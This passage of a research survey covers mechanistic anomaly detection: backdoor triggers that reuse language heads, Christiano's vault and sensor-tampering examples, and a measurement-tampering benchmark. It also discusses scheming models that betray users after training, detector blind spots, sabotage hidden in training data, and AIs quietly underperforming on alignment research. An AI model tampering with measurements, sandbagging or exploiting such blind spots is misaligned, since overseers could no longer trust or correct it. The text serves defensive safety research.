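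They then located the heads by activation patching, which inserts an activation from one run of the model into another:

- **Trigger heads.** The researchers ran the model on an English context followed by a fake trigger. They replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much this raised the log probability of the first token of the French or German continuation.
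- **Language heads.** They ran the model on an English context without any trigger. They replaced one head's output with its average output on contexts in the target language, and measured the same change.

For each model and language, they compared the ten heads with the largest effects in each test using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the index was 0.33 for French (five shared heads) and 0.43 for German (six). Across all three models, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. Two random lists would have an index below 0.01.

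Further tests supported the idea that the triggers use normal language components. Many of the same language heads were important for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so planting the triggers hadn't created these heads. The head with the most overlap usually produced a similar output whether the trigger or an ordinary context had set the language. The cosine similarity between the two outputs was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13.

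Ablation gave mixed evidence. Removing the shared heads made the models much worse at predicting German continuations, with or without the trigger. It had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models had seen so much French in training that they had other ways to produce it.

They conclude that triggers take over existing language components rather than form new circuits. They argue that if backdoors from pretraining work this way, detectors that look for unusual activations have a "blind spot". However, they didn't test any detector, and their results don't show that one would fail. Between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads. They also ranked only attention heads, so their results don't show whether the triggers rely on separate MLPs.

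The model also has to recognise the trigger before it can switch languages. Lasnier and colleagues found that information about the trigger forms within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, while most of the important heads in the 8-billion-parameter model are in the last third. A detector at an early layer could therefore find something unusual even if the later layers look the same as they do on French text. Consistent with this, Antoun and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features detected the French trigger much better at layer 15 than at layer 26.

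The blind spot is more serious for detectors that examine only late layers, and for circuit–model divergence, which misses any influence passing through components already in the circuit. It also weakens the claim that a backdoor always involves two clearly different mechanisms. In these models, recognising the trigger seems to be a separate step, but the two mechanisms share much of the route from there to the output.

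Lasnier and colleagues propose monitoring the heads known to control a behaviour. This requires knowing which behaviour to watch for. They leave open whether harmful backdoors would also use existing components. Switching to French is a harmless skill the model already has, but writing vulnerable code on a certain date might work differently.

### Behaviour that nobody trained

Jenner and colleagues point out that even if researchers planted backdoors more naturally, the models would still have been trained to produce the bad behaviour. A scheming model, one that behaves well only until it has a chance to take control, might instead produce it for the first time when that chance arrives.

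Fine-tuning a model on trusted data is a fairly good way to remove a backdoor, because it can overwrite behaviour the model learned from separate training examples. It would be pointless against a scheming model, because the trusted data is more of the normal training data, on which the model already behaves well.

Functional attribution relies on the backdoor using parameters that matter little for normal answers. Training on triggered examples can create such parameters. If nobody trains the bad behaviour, the model may have to produce it with parameters it already uses for normal answers, which could affect how well the method works.

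Christiano expected something like this. He describes a video-prediction model that secretly pursues another goal and predicts accurately during training only to survive. Once deployed, it gives false predictions that help to start a rebellion. In his account, honest and false predictions use the same parts of the model but vary for different reasons. During training, the predictions change because the model's beliefs about the world change, while its decision to report them honestly stays fixed. After deployment, they change because the model's strategy changes. A detector would have to pick up this difference even if every component had also been active during training, which is harder than detecting a separate response to a checkerboard.

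### Tests without a planted mechanism

Jenner and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples and broken spurious correlations may be better substitutes for scheming than backdoors. They also recommend naturally occurring differences in mechanism, like Christiano's example of a story character who answers a question wrongly. The table compares these with backdoors.

| Test | Did someone plant the mechanism? | Did training include the behaviour? | Is the true mechanism known? |
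|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Natural mechanism distinction | No | Yes | Only through indirect checks |
| Adversarial example | No | No | Often not |
| Broken spurious correlation | No | Usually not | Only if someone has checked what the model relies on |

A spurious correlation breaks when a feature that accompanied the right answer in training no longer does. For example, a classifier might see cows only on grass during training and then be given a picture of an empty meadow. If it calls the meadow a cow because it has always relied on grass, it reaches a wrong answer by its normal mechanism. To test mechanistic anomaly detection with this example, an experimenter would first have to show that the classifier normally relies on the cow as well.

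Adversarial examples work without anyone planting a backdoor or training the model to respond to one, but researchers often don't understand how they work. That makes it hard to say what a detector has found when it flags one.

Christiano also proposed small artificial worlds in which the experimenter knows the true cause of every observation. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. A pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. Sensors at two points on a 100 × 100 grid report whether a cell is alive. In every trusted example where the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider triggered both as it travelled between them. The detector has to flag cases in which two separate gliders happen to trigger the sensors 200 steps apart.

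This setup resembles the vault more closely than a backdoor does. The model's only task is to predict the sensors and the state of the grid, and the two causes exist in the world it predicts, so nobody has to plant a trigger or train the model to misbehave. Christiano expected such problems to be relatively easy versions of eliciting latent knowledge, but thought that solving them through mechanistic anomaly detection would still be difficult.

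Few experiments so far have used unplanted anomalies. Tests on adversarial images by Keenan and colleagues and by EleutherAI had mixed results and used image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about a language model that changes its strategy.

Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that every benchmark with a known answer might be a poor substitute for the real problem, and that it could be hard to tell whether this is so. They suggest using many benchmarks, each with a different difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. They also propose making the tests harder than necessary, for instance by fine-tuning a model to evade the detector.

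## Harmless unusual mechanisms and harmful usual ones

In a backdoor experiment, the anomalous mechanism is also the one to stop, because researchers planted it to stand for something harmful. Outside such experiments, a detector may flag a mechanism that is new but harmless, or pass one that is familiar but harmful. An operator who blocks every flagged input and runs all the others will be wrong in both cases.

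### Three routes to a safe-looking diamond

Christiano describes the first of these problems in the appendix to his 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In his vault, the diamond can appear safe for three reasons:

1. Nobody tries to steal it.
2. Someone tries, and a clever defence stops them.
3. Someone steals it and tampers with the sensors.

The diamond really is safe on the first two routes. But if the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, a successful defence is as new to the detector as tampering is. Christiano thinks his method can probably distinguish tampering from a successful defence, but fears it can also distinguish a successful defence from an undisturbed vault. It would then "work too well" and flag a creative solution as readily as a theft.

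His ε rule shows why. Suppose an undisturbed vault has a probability of 0.9985 on trusted data, a successful defence 0.0005 and tampering 0.001. With an ε of 0.002, the undisturbed vault alone is a plausibly good set of reasons, so the detector flags both the defence and the tampering. No other value of ε would flag tampering alone, because tampering is more probable than a successful defence, and any ε small enough to leave the defence unflagged would leave tampering unflagged too.

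A designer could add failed thefts to the trusted set, but only those stopped by defences that someone has already thought of. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center post, Vaniver argued that the important cases typically require an AI system to act for unusual reasons. For example, a new cancer drug can't cure patients "for the normal reason" if no earlier drug has cured them. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but need not stay healthy for the normal reason. The test would then cover only the steps from the patient's health to the camera image, much as Xu suggested leaving the choice of action out of the test. With the test limited in this way, an AI system could still find treatments that nobody understands.

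### Where the causes of two readings meet

To apply the test this way, the detector has to locate "the diamond is safe" among the steps that lead to the picture. Christiano sees no way to do this with one sensor, because nothing distinguishes that step from the ones before and after it. He adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond, and looks for the earliest point where the causes of the two readings meet. On the first two routes, the causes meet at the diamond being safe.

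The new rule scores an explanation by how much of the agreement between the camera and the plate it covers. As before, the detector considers every explanation that covers nearly all of the trusted behaviour and picks the one that scores lowest on the new input. But the explanation must now also account for each reading separately on that input. The table lists the links an explanation might contain and what forces the detector to include them.

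| Link | What requires it |
|---|---|
| No theft → diamond safe | Trusted data |
| Diamond safe → camera looks right, and diamond safe → plate looks right | Trusted data |
| Variation in the diamond's safety → agreement between the sensors | Trusted data |
| Clever defence → diamond safe | The separate readings, if a defence saved the diamond |
| Tampering → camera looks right, and tampering → plate looks right | The separate readings, if someone tampered |
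| Variation in tampering → agreement between the sensors | Nothing |

When a defence has saved the diamond, the explanation must include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety, because without it the explanation could not account for either reading. The explanation already includes the links from the diamond's safety to the agreement, so it explains the agreement and the detector passes the input. When someone has tampered, the explanation must include the effect on each sensor, but it can omit the last link in the table. The agreement then looks like a coincidence, and the detector flags the input.

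A robber who tampers with both sensors is also a common cause of both readings. This doesn't defeat the test, because tampering was never the common cause of the readings in the trusted data. The trusted data needs some variation, such as plain thefts that both sensors record, or there would be no agreement to explain.

The proposal also requires the model to compute in one place whether the diamond is safe and to use the result for both predictions, on new inputs as well as trusted ones. The Redwood Research study *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) warns that a model might process unfamiliar inputs with entirely different structure, leaving no shared computation for the explanation to pass through. Christiano thought the proposal plausible for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation, but mostly set it aside until ARC had worked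 out the details of its explanations.

### How new a defence can be

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, doubts that any boundary will separate harmless novelty from tampering. In his example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the trusted set contains no nanobots. The AI builds its own swarm, which shoots down the robber's, and the diamond drops back into place. The diamond is safe, but he finds it hard to believe that a detector would count this as the usual explanation and still flag tampered cameras.

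His colleagues agreed that a detector fitted to examples would raise some false alarms of this kind, but only for outlandish events, while he expected them whenever a robber used a slightly different drill. He wondered whether this was a real disagreement, since nobody had an algorithm whose behaviour they could predict.

False alarms matter less if someone can check them. Christiano argues that a detector must handle new situations correctly to solve the vault problem, but that flagging everything new and applying oversight there may be enough to catch a deceptive model. Jenner similarly argues that if people can establish with enough effort that no tampering occurred, they could build a trusted set so broad that flagging everything outside it is acceptable. He imagines a company staffed by AI systems, whose auditor investigates flagged activities in more depth than would be practical for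 all activities.

This reply fails when the auditor can't find out what happened even with more effort. Jenner says the owner might then have to treat every suspicious activity as harmful, which would penalise honest inventions along with fraud. The Alignment Research Center post adds that in some high-stakes situations, even a temporary shutdown to investigate an alarm could cause a catastrophe. How much of a problem benign novelty is therefore depends on the people who receive the alarms as well as on the detector.

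### Undoing part of a plan

ARC later proposed to recognise tampering by the fact that undoing half of the plan can make the cameras disagree, which does not seem to happen with honest actions. For example, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault. Undoing half of an honest defence may make the diamond disappear, but all the cameras will show that it has. Roger and colleagues also discuss the idea that failed tampering may leave evidence.

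A predictor could test this without anyone carrying out the plan. The detector would remove different subsets of the proposed actions and check whether the model ever predicts contradictory readings. Matolcsi calls the idea clever, but gives a counterexample in which the AI guards the diamond and both cameras while the robber tries to steal the diamond and fake the pictures.

| Full plan | What the detector removes | Camera 1 | Camera 2 |
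|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the vault | The lock | Empty | Empty |
| Fake both cameras after a theft | The fake on camera 2 | Diamond | Empty |
| Guard the diamond and both cameras | The guards on the diamond and camera 1 | Diamond | Empty |

The last plan is honest, but undoing part of it produces the same contradiction as undoing part of the tampering. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution yet. Roger and colleagues also raise this problem, and note that a detector that could tell these cases apart might help train an AI to protect its sensors from others.

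The test can also miss tampering. If the AI hires someone to fake both cameras, removing that one action leaves two accurate pictures of an empty vault. ARC would respond by removing parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan, such as the fact that the hired person will fake camera 1. Matolcsi doesn't understand how this would work in general. The explanation of an honest defence also relies on facts such as constant gravity, and he has no idea whether the predicted pictures would stay consistent without them. He says he may have misunderstood the proposal.

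He is less worried about how much computation this takes. A plan with 30 actions has about a billion subsets, but an efficient search might not need to try them all. He also sees promise in experiments that delete parts of a model's input or add noise to its activations, but doubts that they have much to do with ARC's heuristic arguments.

### A slow trusted model as the standard

Benign novelty is no longer a problem if a trusted model defines the right answer. In ARC's safe distillation, for example, an anomaly is any input on which the fast, untrusted model disagrees with the slow, trusted one. If the slow model would also have approved the nanobot defence, the defence is normal, however strange it looks. Matolcsi reports that ARC sees this as a case any full solution must be able to handle.

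He doubts it makes the detector easier to build, because the designer would still have to match parts of the fast model to the slow model's reasoning. He expects this to be as hopeless in realistic systems as in his chess example. The slow model might write out a long chain of thought where the fast one answers in a single pass. It might also search the web or consult people. An explanation of why the two usually agree would then have to include regularities in web content and in how people tend to answer.

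Matolcsi concludes that the designer would still have to detect anomalies from a set of examples, as in the general problem. The designer could at least score such a detector by running the slow model afterwards on a sample of inputs to see which alarms were correct.

### The measurement-tampering benchmark

Roger and colleagues built four datasets that test whether a detector can distinguish tampering from harmless novelty. Each input describes a situation and has several yes-or-no measurements of some outcome. In the trusted set, every measurement is correct. The untrusted inputs are harder, and sometimes all of an input's measurements are positive although the outcome did not occur. Roger and colleagues call these inputs fake positives, and call an input a real positive if the outcome occurred and all the measurements are positive.

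| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is still in a Python list after a protector's and a robber's code has run | Shine, hardness, and whether the printed list mentions a diamond | Programs made from 29 simple templates |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story really reaches its profit target | What an auditor finds on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | Stories in simple language with fewer variations |
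| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and film references | Instructions without other edits that imitate these three |
| Function correctness | A function does what its description asks | The results of its tests | Functions of four lines or fewer |

In one fake positive from the diamond dataset, the robber removes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector's code has also altered the functions that report the shine and the contents. In the function dataset, a program that should add two numbers doubles the first one, but it passes its tests because they check only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

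A detector's score is its AUROC for rating real positives above fake ones. The untrusted real positives are unlike the trusted data too, so a detector that was equally suspicious of everything new would score 0.5. The stories make this especially hard because the AI often earns its profit through hacking, identity theft or forgery. These plans count as real positives if the money is really there, although few people would call them harmless. The benchmark tests only whether a detector can tell if the sensors are right, not whether it can tell if someone should stop the plan.

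### Methods and results on the benchmark

For each dataset, Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the false ones. They then tried to turn it into a detector without using the true outcomes of untrusted inputs. Their simple baselines fine-tuned the model to predict the measurements, either on the trusted set alone or on all the data. The main alternatives were:

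- **Probing for evidence of tampering.** A linear probe learns to separate trusted inputs from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict each other. The hope is that it will also recognise tampering that succeeded completely.
- **Dirtiness probing.** A probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives. It may be more confident on the fake ones if they are stranger than the real ones.
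- **Probing after concept erasure.** The researchers remove the direction in the activations that separates inputs with all measurements positive from the rest. They then train a probe on the trusted set, in the hope that it finds the true outcome instead.
- **Exclusion fine-tuning.** The researchers leave some of the untrusted data out when they train the model to predict whether all the measurements will be positive. This is meant to stop the model from linking signs of tampering to that prediction, while keeping the link from the true outcome.

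The first method uses the idea that failed tampering leaves contradictions. The last method is a practical attempt at something like Christiano's two-sensor proposal, since it relies on several readings sharing a cause.

The table gives the models' AUROC at predicting whether all the measurements would be positive, along with the outcome of the detection tests.

| Dataset | AUROC for predicting the measurements | Detection of fake positives |
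|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.93 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | 0.91 | Probing for evidence of tampering did best, but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | 0.75 | Probing for evidence of tampering clearly beat the baselines, but not a probe trained on the true outcomes |
| Function correctness | 0.80 | No method beat the simple baselines |

It is unclear how good the diamond results are. When presenting the results, Roger and colleagues write that no method came close to a probe trained on the true outcomes, but in their discussion they write that some methods almost matched it on both the diamonds and the stories.

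On the stories, the baselines and exclusion fine-tuning either failed or tended to rate fake positives above real ones. What the model learned from the trusted set therefore sometimes led it to rank new inputs in the wrong order, as happened with some of the activation detectors on quirky models.

The successful method works only if contradictory measurements are a sign of tampering. This holds reasonably well for the diamonds and the stories. In the function dataset, a program that passes some tests and fails others is usually just badly written, so a probe trained on such cases learns little about tampering. Roger and colleagues don't know whether the failures there reflect a real weakness of the methods or an unrealistic dataset.

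In about half of the generated data, the diamond is present but at least one sensor would have given a positive reading without it. The researchers kept these difficult inputs for training but excluded them from the diamond test, because a diamond detector and a tampering detector could reasonably disagree about them. The scores therefore don't measure how detectors handle good outcomes that come with unnecessary tampering.

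No one trained a model to evade the detectors, either. An AI rewarded for good measurements would learn to avoid contradictions between them, and the best method would then lose its training examples. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or that developers could train a copy of the AI to tamper in a safer environment.

### Betrayal for the usual reason

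A familiar mechanism can do harm by making a mistake. Christiano worries less about this, because developers can train the model on the new data once they see that a prediction was wrong. A model that has pursued its own goals all along is a harder case.

Matolcsi argues that such a model betrays its users for the same reason it behaved well in training. Good behavior helped it gain power in the long run, and it turns on them once betrayal helps more. He expects that a detector that defined reasons narrowly enough to distinguish the betrayal from the good behavior would also flag many harmless new situations. He adds that the model may already have committed small, invisible acts of sabotage in training, so the betrayal would not be entirely new.

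Christiano had answered an earlier version of this objection in the comments under the Alignment Research Center post, where Vikrant Varma suggested that deceptive reasoning might be one of the causes of normal behaviour, and so belong to the normal explanation. Christiano imagines a model that considers on every input whether to tell the truth or betray its users, and always decides to tell the truth in training. An explanation can replace that decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for everything the model did in training. When the model later lies and says the diamond will stay in the vault, this explanation predicts an honest answer, so the detector flags the lie.

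Jenner similarly replies that a sufficient explanation must cover why a particular output serves the model's goals, not only that the model does whatever serves them. He hopes that a good enough explanation would have to mention whether the model believes a takeover can succeed. The belief that it can is new when the model attempts one, even if the goal is old. This is close to Xu's answer about the system that checks the date every day, with a belief in place of the date.

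Both replies depend on the trusted data being clean. Suppose the model secretly sabotaged one training answer in 1,000, and the designer, believing the data was cleaner, set ε to 0.0005. An explanation with the constant "tell the truth" would cover only 99.9% of the behaviour, less than the required 99.95%. Every acceptable explanation would then have to include some of the model's real decision to deceive, and might cover the later betrayal too. Jenner acknowledges that in this scenario the trusted data already comes from an AI scheming against its users. He would not rely on the detector alone unless he were highly confident in it.

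An AI can cause harm without falsifying measurements or suddenly changing its behaviour. Roger and colleagues give the example of AI systems that avoid doing good alignment research. If people can't judge intermediate results, there may be no short-term outcome to measure and nothing for the AI to tamper with. Even a perfect tampering detector would miss this. A detector of unusual mechanisms would probably miss it too if the same mechanism had produced poor work throughout the trusted set.
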